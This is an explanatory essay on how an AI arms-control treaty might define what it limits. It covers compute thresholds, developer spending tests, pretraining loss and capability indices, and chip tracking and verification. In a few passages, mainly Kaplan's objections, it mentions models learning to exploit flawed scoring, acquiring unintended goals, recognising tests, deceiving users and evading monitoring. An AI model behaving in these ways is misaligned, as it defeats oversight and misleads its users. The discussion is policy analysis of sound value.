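Their first complaint is that model size has become a poor guide to ability. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Compute is also getting harder to count. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a saved copy, drafters have to decide whether to count the lost work. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its training continues for as long as it is in use.

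Some dangers also come from the developer rather than any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also have a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with that knowledge. Testing each model alone would not reveal what the two could do together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that capability triggers would discourage thorough testing and so weaken the company research that the public relies on to learn about these dangers.

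One proposal includes sample wording for a law, which defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose another figure or count only spending on computation. Covered developers might have to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they had found. Because the definition applies to developers rather than models, nobody would have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. A similar question about missiles troubled the drafters of SALT II.

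The list of leading companies also changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so legislators would have to update the definition less often. *The California Report* cites American banking law, which already imposes closer supervision on banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The report warns that a test of company size can also cover large firms that are only exploring AI. The sample wording largely avoids this by counting only money spent on AI research.

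It still requires a functional definition, however. Research counts if it has the "express or foreseeable aim" of enabling a model to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, and a company near the threshold could argue that some of its engineers were working on something narrower. In 2026, Lawfare discussed a plan for a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. That plan would also need a test to identify those developers.

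### Small teams, split companies and state laboratories

The sample law would not cover a company that spent $900 million a year on AI, though at 2025 prices that company could pay for hundreds of training runs at MIRI's limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest developers may not be enough. They say they have no very good answer for the rest, but argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. SB 53's findings similarly state that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need more legislation. This position is reasonable for a law meant to keep a government informed, but much weaker for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, because a small team's model could cause one too.

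A company could also split itself up, for example by dividing $2.4 billion of annual spending among three subsidiaries that spend $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier the evasion would be obvious. They are probably right within one country. But if the subsidiaries were in three countries, each government would see only one subsidiary's accounts, so a treaty would need a rule on common control and an exchange of financial records.

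State laboratories are the hardest case for an international agreement. They have no revenue, their budgets may be secret, and a ministry can give them chips and electricity that never appear as research spending. A government could also move work from a covered company into a ministry, or hide a state programme inside a company, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat. Drafters could cover any public or private organisation with enough computing equipment, but the agreement would then depend on counting chips again.

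The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This definition is clear, but it permanently fixed the list of nuclear-weapon states. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons and has stayed out. An AI treaty that named today's leading companies would be equally clear but could miss companies that become leaders later.

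### Space weapons and the turn to behaviour

Diplomats have argued for decades over what a space weapon is. The Outer Space Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction from orbit. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing any weapon in space. Their draft defined a weapon by its function, as any device in space specially produced or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects, whatever physical principle it used.

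Useful satellites can do the same things as weapons. In January 2022 a Chinese satellite docked with a dead navigation satellite and towed it out of the way of working ones. A satellite that can do this could also drag away a rival's. Under a test based on the builder's intent, the owner can say that the satellite is for clearing debris, while a test based on capability would ban every repair satellite. The draft also left out missiles fired from the ground, because they are not placed in space, although China had used one to destroy one of its own satellites in 2007. The United States rejected the proposal, partly because it saw no way to verify compliance.

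Some governments then focused on behaviour in space rather than on objects. In December 2020 the UN General Assembly adopted a British proposal that asked states which actions in space they considered responsible or threatening. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. That December, 155 states voted for a UN resolution calling on others to make the same promise. Nine voted against, including Russia and China.

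Countries can apply this rule without defining a space weapon. A missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that several countries can track by radar. Russia's test in November 2021 left more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. But the promise is voluntary, and a government that makes it can keep its missiles, test them against empty points in space, or develop satellites that attack other satellites.

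A similar rule for AI would need to apply to an act that outsiders can observe, such as a company publishing a model's parameters. Using a powerful model inside the company leaves no such public evidence.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms, and took more than a decade to approach a shared description. By 2025 the working text described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks.

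This is a capability test, and it covers some old weapons. Many warships carry guns that, in automatic mode, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it before a sailor could react. Few governments want to ban these. The working text therefore included rules on how armed forces use the weapons, such as limits on the types of target and on where and how long a weapon may operate, rather than proposing to prohibit everything that fits the description. A broad definition does less harm when the restrictions depend on conduct, because a navy can keep its guns if it uses them within the limits.

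A rule about use can still require definitions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites other researchers who propose a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of humans. These researchers also want governments to agree on levels of autonomy, since such a ban requires a way to tell when a weapon is acting independently.

On 21 November 2026 the governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. Experts have two years to write them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

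### A human in military decisions

Two days before the Geneva decision, President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement restricts how AI is used without defining which systems are covered, so it would apply to models of any size and to military laboratories as well as private companies. President Biden and Xi took the same approach in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

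Bessent described the new understanding in several ways, without citing an agreed text. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing one target, while a general's approval of the whole campaign might satisfy the last. He also called AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, which could exclude every existing system if used in a treaty.

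Rules about use can also be too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs and services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's software chooses who sees the ad.

Their stronger objection is that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users may be the ones it deceives, and they may have no way to notice. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons, which Amodei proposed to the Security Council, would give governments a clear rule to enforce, but it has a related weakness. A model able to design such weapons could still exist, and a terrorist who obtained a copy would ignore the ban.

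## Does a fixed measure keep tracking dangerous capability?

Treaties often last for decades, and a limit that separates dangerous AI from harmless AI today may not do so in three years. Many supporters of capability definitions think this rules out a threshold set at a fixed number of operations. Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that capability tests go out of date too. The United States has relevant experience from 1991 to 2006, when it controlled computer exports by a single measure of speed.

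### Export limits on fast computers

The measure was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit rose from 195 in 1991 to 85,000 by the time President Clinton left office, and President George W. Bush raised it to 190,000 in 2002. Those last two figures applied to exports to about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India. The limit rose about 970-fold in eleven years, nearly doubling every year.

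Officials repeatedly raised the threshold because ordinary products kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, with pictures of tanks because the machine was fast enough to fall under some of the export controls.

A government-commissioned study led by Seymour Goodman of Stanford University had explained in 1995 when a limit on computer speed could work. It has to be higher than the speed of machines too common to control, and lower than the speed that important military work requires. Once common machines are fast enough for that work, no useful limit is left. This had already happened for some purposes by the late 1990s. American laboratories had used computers slower than Apple's desktop to design many of the nuclear warheads still in service.

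Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective, because buyers could get around them with clusters of uncontrolled computers. It called MTOPS outdated and recommended that a panel of experts look for alternatives. It criticized the controls again in 2002, when Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. By then the limit was tracking the computer market instead of the danger. The official justification dealt mainly with how widely available such computers were and did not assess what a foreign military could do with them, although the law required this.

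In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure that the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on. The new measure counts only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need. It also gives vector processors, the kind used in purpose-built supercomputers, three times the weight of ordinary ones. It separated supercomputers from office machines better than MTOPS had, but the limit still went out of date and had to be raised, from 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second at the start to 29 trillion by 2018.

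Clusters are less of a problem for a limit on training compute, because the limit applies to the total number of operations, however many machines share the work. But Goodman's two bounds are converging faster in AI, because chips are getting cheaper and the computation needed for a given ability is falling. The computation needed to simulate a given warhead stayed roughly the same as computers improved.

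### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

The computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls as developers find better model designs, data and training methods. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and estimate it by comparing how much computation models from different years needed to reach the same score. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that the requirement falls by a factor of about six each year. An earlier study led by Ho put the factor at nearly three.

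Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. At a sixfold yearly gain, three years later it needs

10²⁶ ÷ 6³ = 10²⁶ ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

| Years from now | Compute needed, sixfold gain | Compute needed, threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

At the faster rate, developers could reach this ability without crossing the European Union's threshold after about fifteen months, and without crossing the limit in MIRI's proposed ban after about two years and seven months. By the fourth year, sixteen H100s could do the training in less than five months, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep that many chips unmonitored. At the slower rate, developers would need a little over four years to reach this ability within MIRI's limit. For this reason,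 MIRI also proposes banning research that makes training more efficient.

The sixfold figure is an average over many benchmarks, and nobody knows whether it holds for making pathogens or breaking into computers. Some new methods help large training runs more than small ones, and companies keep many of their best methods secret. A small group trying to stay below a limit would therefore probably gain efficiency more slowly than the leading companies. Even so, the threefold column shows that a treaty's limit would need changing after only a few years.

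Leading companies are already training some of their best models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Many used far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Some of the most capable models of 2026 were therefore not frontier models under California's law in its first year in force.

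Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume that bigger pretraining runs lead to more advanced abilities, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer. GPT-5 soon became an example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025, citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI had used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP.

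Transformer also gave reasons to think the pause was temporary. Companies were short of chips, and for a while they had cheaper ways to improve their models. If pretraining runs grow again, the most capable models may once more be the ones above the thresholds. That would help officials identify the leading models, but it wouldn't stop smaller models from catching up with today's dangerous ones.

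### Pachocki's proposal to measure prediction

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure closer to ability. He wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model (one that has finished pretraining but not the later stages of training) predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tests its own base models on its internal code.

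As the model reads the test text, software records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is then

loss = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so Pachocki calls the loss "log-perplexity". A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, so the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki matched OpenAI's figures to what its models could do.

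| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

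Pachocki argues that progress on this one number led to all these abilities, while the benchmarks people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS pointed out that he didn't name a first limit or a date.

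Loss is an attractive measure because it accounts for algorithmic progress in pretraining. If the limit were 0.70 and a developer found a way to reach it with a tenth of the computation, the developer would still have to stop at 0.70. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus called loss a much better direction than compute alone for this reason, in a comment reproduced by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. A developer can also measure loss during pretraining and stop at the limit, before later training turns the base model into a working agent.

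Pachocki lists four weaknesses:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, and step-by-step reasoning in particular makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that is possible.

The problem of comparing losses between companies looks solvable. Part of the problem is that companies may split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict but fewer in number. Suppose one company's software splits a file into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. Another company's software splits the same file into 200 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.95 per token, for a total of 190. The second model predicted the file better, although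 its loss per token is worse. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing the total by the file's size in bytes rather than by the number of tokens. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test and reported a score of 0.819, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's scores because both companies split text in the same way.

The unknown minimum is harder to deal with. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so no model could reach zero loss. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.60. A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of its avoidable error, and improving again from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of what is left. The two improvements might matter equally, but the second lowers the loss by only half as much. If so, a treaty that spaced its limits evenly would allow larger and larger gains in ability from one limit to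 the next.

Loss also doesn't indicate which dangers to expect. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where danger begins, much like MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss reinforcement learning, that companies could manipulate the loss, and that the limit might push them towards riskier ways of training.

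He supported the point about reinforcement learning by comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家 reported his figures. The last column adds scores from Epoch's own version, with uncertainty ranges in brackets, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
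|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

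OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Epoch's ranges for those two models do not overlap, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise. The gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be noise.

The OpenAI models in Kaplan's table differ in loss by at most 0.028, while OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the model that made the mathematical discoveries. The table therefore shows that reinforcement learning can outweigh a small change in loss, but not whether it can outweigh a large one.

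However, OpenAI's longer record supports him. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. On Epoch's index, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. A limit based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

A limit would give companies a reason to manipulate the measure, because they would benefit from a worse score. They now try to get their loss as low as they can, so they probably don't manipulate the scores they publish. Under a limit, a company could exclude the kind of code in the test from pretraining, then teach the model to program in a later stage that the test does not cover. Pachocki acknowledges in a footnote that GPT-2's and GPT-3's scores on code are a poor guide to their general abilities because of what OpenAI trained them on. Other companies could produce the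 same distortion on purpose.

Kaplan's last objection is that a company limited in pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning. If the software that scores a model's attempts has flaws, the model may learn to exploit them, or acquire goals its developer did not intend. He cites automated ratings of misaligned behaviour in recent Claude models, which fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. His argument about incentives doesn't depend on these ratings, which are weak evidence because they cover only four models and, as he notes, larger models are better at recognising tests.

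In reporting Anthropic's reply, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that a company waiting at the limit could also use the time to find better training methods. Its next model might then far exceed the old limit as soon as the pause ended. This objection applies equally to a compute threshold or any other limit that doesn't restrict research.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest restricting the research itself by limiting the compute a company uses for activities that improve AI's capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they note that the simplest definition would count everything the company does. The limit would slow algorithmic progress, so any other threshold would stay useful for longer. But someone would have to judge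 which research counts, and companies would call as much of it safety work as they could.

Kaplan wants to use several measures together, including the capability index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He also suggests placing outside auditors inside companies and delaying the internal use of a new model to build its successors. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so they disagree mainly about how much weight to give to loss. Kaplan is right that a limit on loss alone would fail, given how much OpenAI's models improved while their loss stayed the same. That is a reason to add a capability test and stop a developer who crosses either limit. With limits of 0.89 on loss and 145 on the index, both GPT-4.5 and o3 would have triggered a review.

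### The drop in loss in 2026

OpenAI's loss has not stood still since. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models on behalf of METR. They fitted one straight line to the models up to February 2026 and a steeper one to those after it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take

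0.06 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 2.7 years

and at the new rate it would take less than five months. If governments had set a limit at 0.70 in 2025 and expected to have three years to prepare for it, they would have been badly wrong.

People disagree about what caused the sharp fall. Pachocki mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing. He gives automation less credit, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of delayed research all at once, in which case the fall would not last. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape results from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test uses little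 text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it released GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this.

METR found a separate acceleration at Anthropic after examining company data from mid-August to late October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The blogger nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

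If better algorithms produced most of the fall in loss, the computation needed for a given ability may now be dropping even faster than sixfold a year, which would make compute thresholds less useful. If OpenAI mainly used more computation, the thresholds are no less useful than before. OpenAI did not publish each model's training compute alongside its loss, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

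### Do capability scores last longer?

Benchmarks go out of date too, because models eventually answer almost every question correctly. The way Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines benchmarks helps to show why this is a problem. Epoch estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and an s of 0.2. A model that improves from 130 to 135 raises its score from 50% to 73%, which is easy to see. A model that improves by the same amount from 150 to 155 raises its score from 98.2% to 99.3%, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide that.

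METR had this problem with its own measure, which rates models by how long a human programmer would need for the software tasks they can complete. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests could not show where its abilities ended. That November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) said that models' capabilities were still getting harder to measure.

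Evaluators can add harder tests, but then they have to recalculate the index, and older models' scores may change. Epoch keeps its scale stable by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A treaty could likewise define its line as "as capable as GPT-5", which would keep its meaning as long as evaluators had a working copy of GPT-5 to run on each new test. This method is less reliable well above the two fixed scores, because the distance between scores of 170 and 180 depends heavily on Epoch's formula and choice of benchmarks.

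That choice matters even for current models. Epoch found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Anthropic's and Epoch's versions of the capabilities index also differ. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's includes more programming and more tasks that models carry out as agents. If a treaty set its threshold at 148, o3 would exceed it on Anthropic's version but not on Epoch's.

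A high score may also overstate what a model can do outside a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths people infer from index scores with those OpenAI and Google see in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A threshold based on the index could therefore cover models well before they could do much damage. The gap is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because an attacker can keep retrying until the model succeeds once.

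A general score also doesn't track any particular danger. A model trained only on DNA would fail almost every test in the index and have a very high loss on OpenAI's code, even if it were good at designing viruses. A treaty meant to guard against such viruses has to test for that ability directly. These tests also saturate, but evaluators can then write a harder test for the same ability without changing the treaty's threshold. When a compute threshold goes out of date, the parties have to agree on a new number, even though inspectors can still count operations accurately. Capability definitions are therefore better at tracking danger over time, but only if someone keeps funding new tests.

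### Data that would settle the dispute

Companies could settle the dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan by experiment. Pachocki describes reinforcement learning as drawing out abilities a base model already has. If that is right, each base model should have a maximum capability, and a limit on loss would also cap what later training could achieve. Kaplan's data show large gains at a constant loss but do not show where the gains stop. A company could take several base models with different losses, give each one increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, and see whether the scores level off. If they do, and models with a lower loss level off at higher scores, then loss should play a large part in any limit, but it should play only a small part if the scores keep climbing.

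Companies would also need to publish comparable figures for each model's compute in pretraining and in reinforcement learning, its loss per byte on a shared text that no company has trained on, and its results on tests for specific dangers such as hacking and help with pathogens. Researchers could then use the models released before a certain date to predict which later ones would be dangerous, making separate predictions from compute, loss and a general index. The measure that missed the fewest dangerous models, without covering too many harmless ones, would be the best proxy. Researchers can't make this comparison with Kaplan's table because it covers only seven models from two companies and includes no tests of specific dangers.

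For compute thresholds, the most useful figure would be the size of the smallest training run that reaches a fixed level on one of those danger tests, measured every year. The sixfold estimate is the nearest substitute, but it comes from general benchmarks. If the smallest run that could produce a model able to help a novice make a pathogen started at 10²⁶ FLOP and halved each year, it might take between six and seven years to fall to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If it shrank tenfold each year, it would take two years.

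## Can governments check each other's compliance?

Even a limit that tracked the danger perfectly would fail if neither side could tell whether the other was complying. The treaty's definition of what it limits determines what an inspector needs to see.

Suppose the United States and China are choosing between two treaties. One bans any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and makes each side declare runs above 10²⁵ in advance. The other has no compute limit but bars either side from using or releasing any model that scores above an agreed level on tests of two abilities: helping novices make pathogens and breaking into computer networks.

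| | Limit on training compute | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Each side declares | AI chips, data centres and large training runs | Models, including unreleased ones, and their test results |
| Inspectors examine | Chips, power and network use, records of training | The models themselves, with safeguards switched off |
| Secrets at risk | How much computing power a country has and how its companies train models | What the best models can do, and perhaps the models themselves |
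| Still uncertain | Whether there are hidden chips, and whether permitted runs have become dangerous | Whether there are hidden models, and whether a tested model can do more than it did |

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors checking a compute limit have three jobs: making sure new chips go to monitored sites, finding undeclared existing chips, and stopping anyone from breaking the rules at the monitored sites.

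New chips are the easiest to control. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. If the tracking failed, governments could halt production, because so few plants are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten think that such a system would work today and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. China makes some of its own AI chips, so it would have to let inspectors into its factories too.

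Tracking new chips does not help with those already sold. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Inspectors may still not know where a chip is, even if they know who owns it. Epoch AI has located sites holding only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

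To find the rest, governments would need outside intelligence, such as satellite images, electricity records, sales records and whistleblowers. Satellite images are especially useful because governments can collect them without permission from the country being observed. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s draw, but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Small data centres look much like other commercial buildings. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a government trying to hide a site might be able to conceal a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

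How much a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit. The table shows how long a cluster running at 40% of its maximum speed would take to reach each of three possible limits.

| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

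A site barely large enough for satellites to detect would need ten months to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, during which an employee might disclose the work or an intelligence agency might notice it. The same site would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so inspectors have to account for almost every chip under MIRI's draft.

### Checking what the declared chips did

At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use and network traffic from outside the machines. If they still have doubts, they can have the power cut and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these measures enough to prevent violations at known sites. The measures are also closer to ready than the rest of the system, because they rely mostly on people, cameras and switches. But neither government would want to shut down an expensive data centre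 every time an inspector was unsure, so researchers are looking for checks that let permitted work continue.

One idea is to keep accounts of computation, much as the IAEA does for plutonium. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s. In a year it can do

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A banned training run of 10²⁶ operations would be 8% of a single large site's total compute. Two methods of estimating Llama 3.1's training compute gave results that differed by about 16%, and an error of that size in estimating the site's compute could hide the banned run. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing.

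They could find out by repeating some of the work. The developer keeps a log of its training data and saves copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose a stretch of the log, rerun the training from one saved copy, and see whether they get the next one. Suppose the log has 1,000 stretches and ten are false. If inspectors rerun 50 at random, each false stretch has a 5% chance of being among them, so the chance of catching at least one is about

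1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If inspectors rerun 200, the chance rises to about 89%, but the checking takes a fifth as much computation as the original training. A successful rerun also shows only that the declared work could have produced the declared model. The chips might have done other work too, so inspectors would still need the accounts.

Other proposals would build the checks into the hardware. Chips could keep a secure record of their own use, or stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence. Researchers have proposed several designs for such chips and for reruns that reveal less about the training, but Koopmanschap and Barten say the details are unfinished. They also leave out how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

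### What else the inspectors would learn

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the website War on the Rocks, considers an agreement much like the compute treaty here. The United States and China would have to declare large training runs and let monitors watch them. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring could make such an agreement harder to reach.

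During the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so checking compliance would require some on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismological estimates. Inspections were also a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

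An inspector checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do military work and how a company organises its most valuable process. To protect these secrets, the inspected government restricts what it hands over. The other government is then less sure that the limit is being kept. Opponents of the treaty in that government's country use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so expose more secrets.

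Daley thinks AI will make this cycle worse. An analyst might work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments by combining a series of minimal reports on chip use with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival could also store the reports and study them years later with better tools.

His remedy is a design requirement he calls "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what information left the building. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but says nobody knows whether this would work for a whole treaty against a determined state.

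Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they feared nuclear war, and expects that governments frightened enough to limit AI would also accept more intrusion. The nuclear precedent is weaker for the United States and China, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and these two countries open some civilian sites voluntarily. START I is a better precedent, because under it two hostile nuclear powers admitted each other's inspectors to missile bases. The CFE treaty protected secrets by letting owners cover sensitive equipment during an inspection.

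These treaties show that governments can break out of Daley's cycle, but hiding the sensitive part of a training run from inspectors would be harder than throwing a sheet over part of a tank. Daley proposes that American and Chinese specialists start testing monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades. He also wants checks during training, because the developer may have copied the model by the time inspectors discover a finished run.

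### Testing a model for the most it can do

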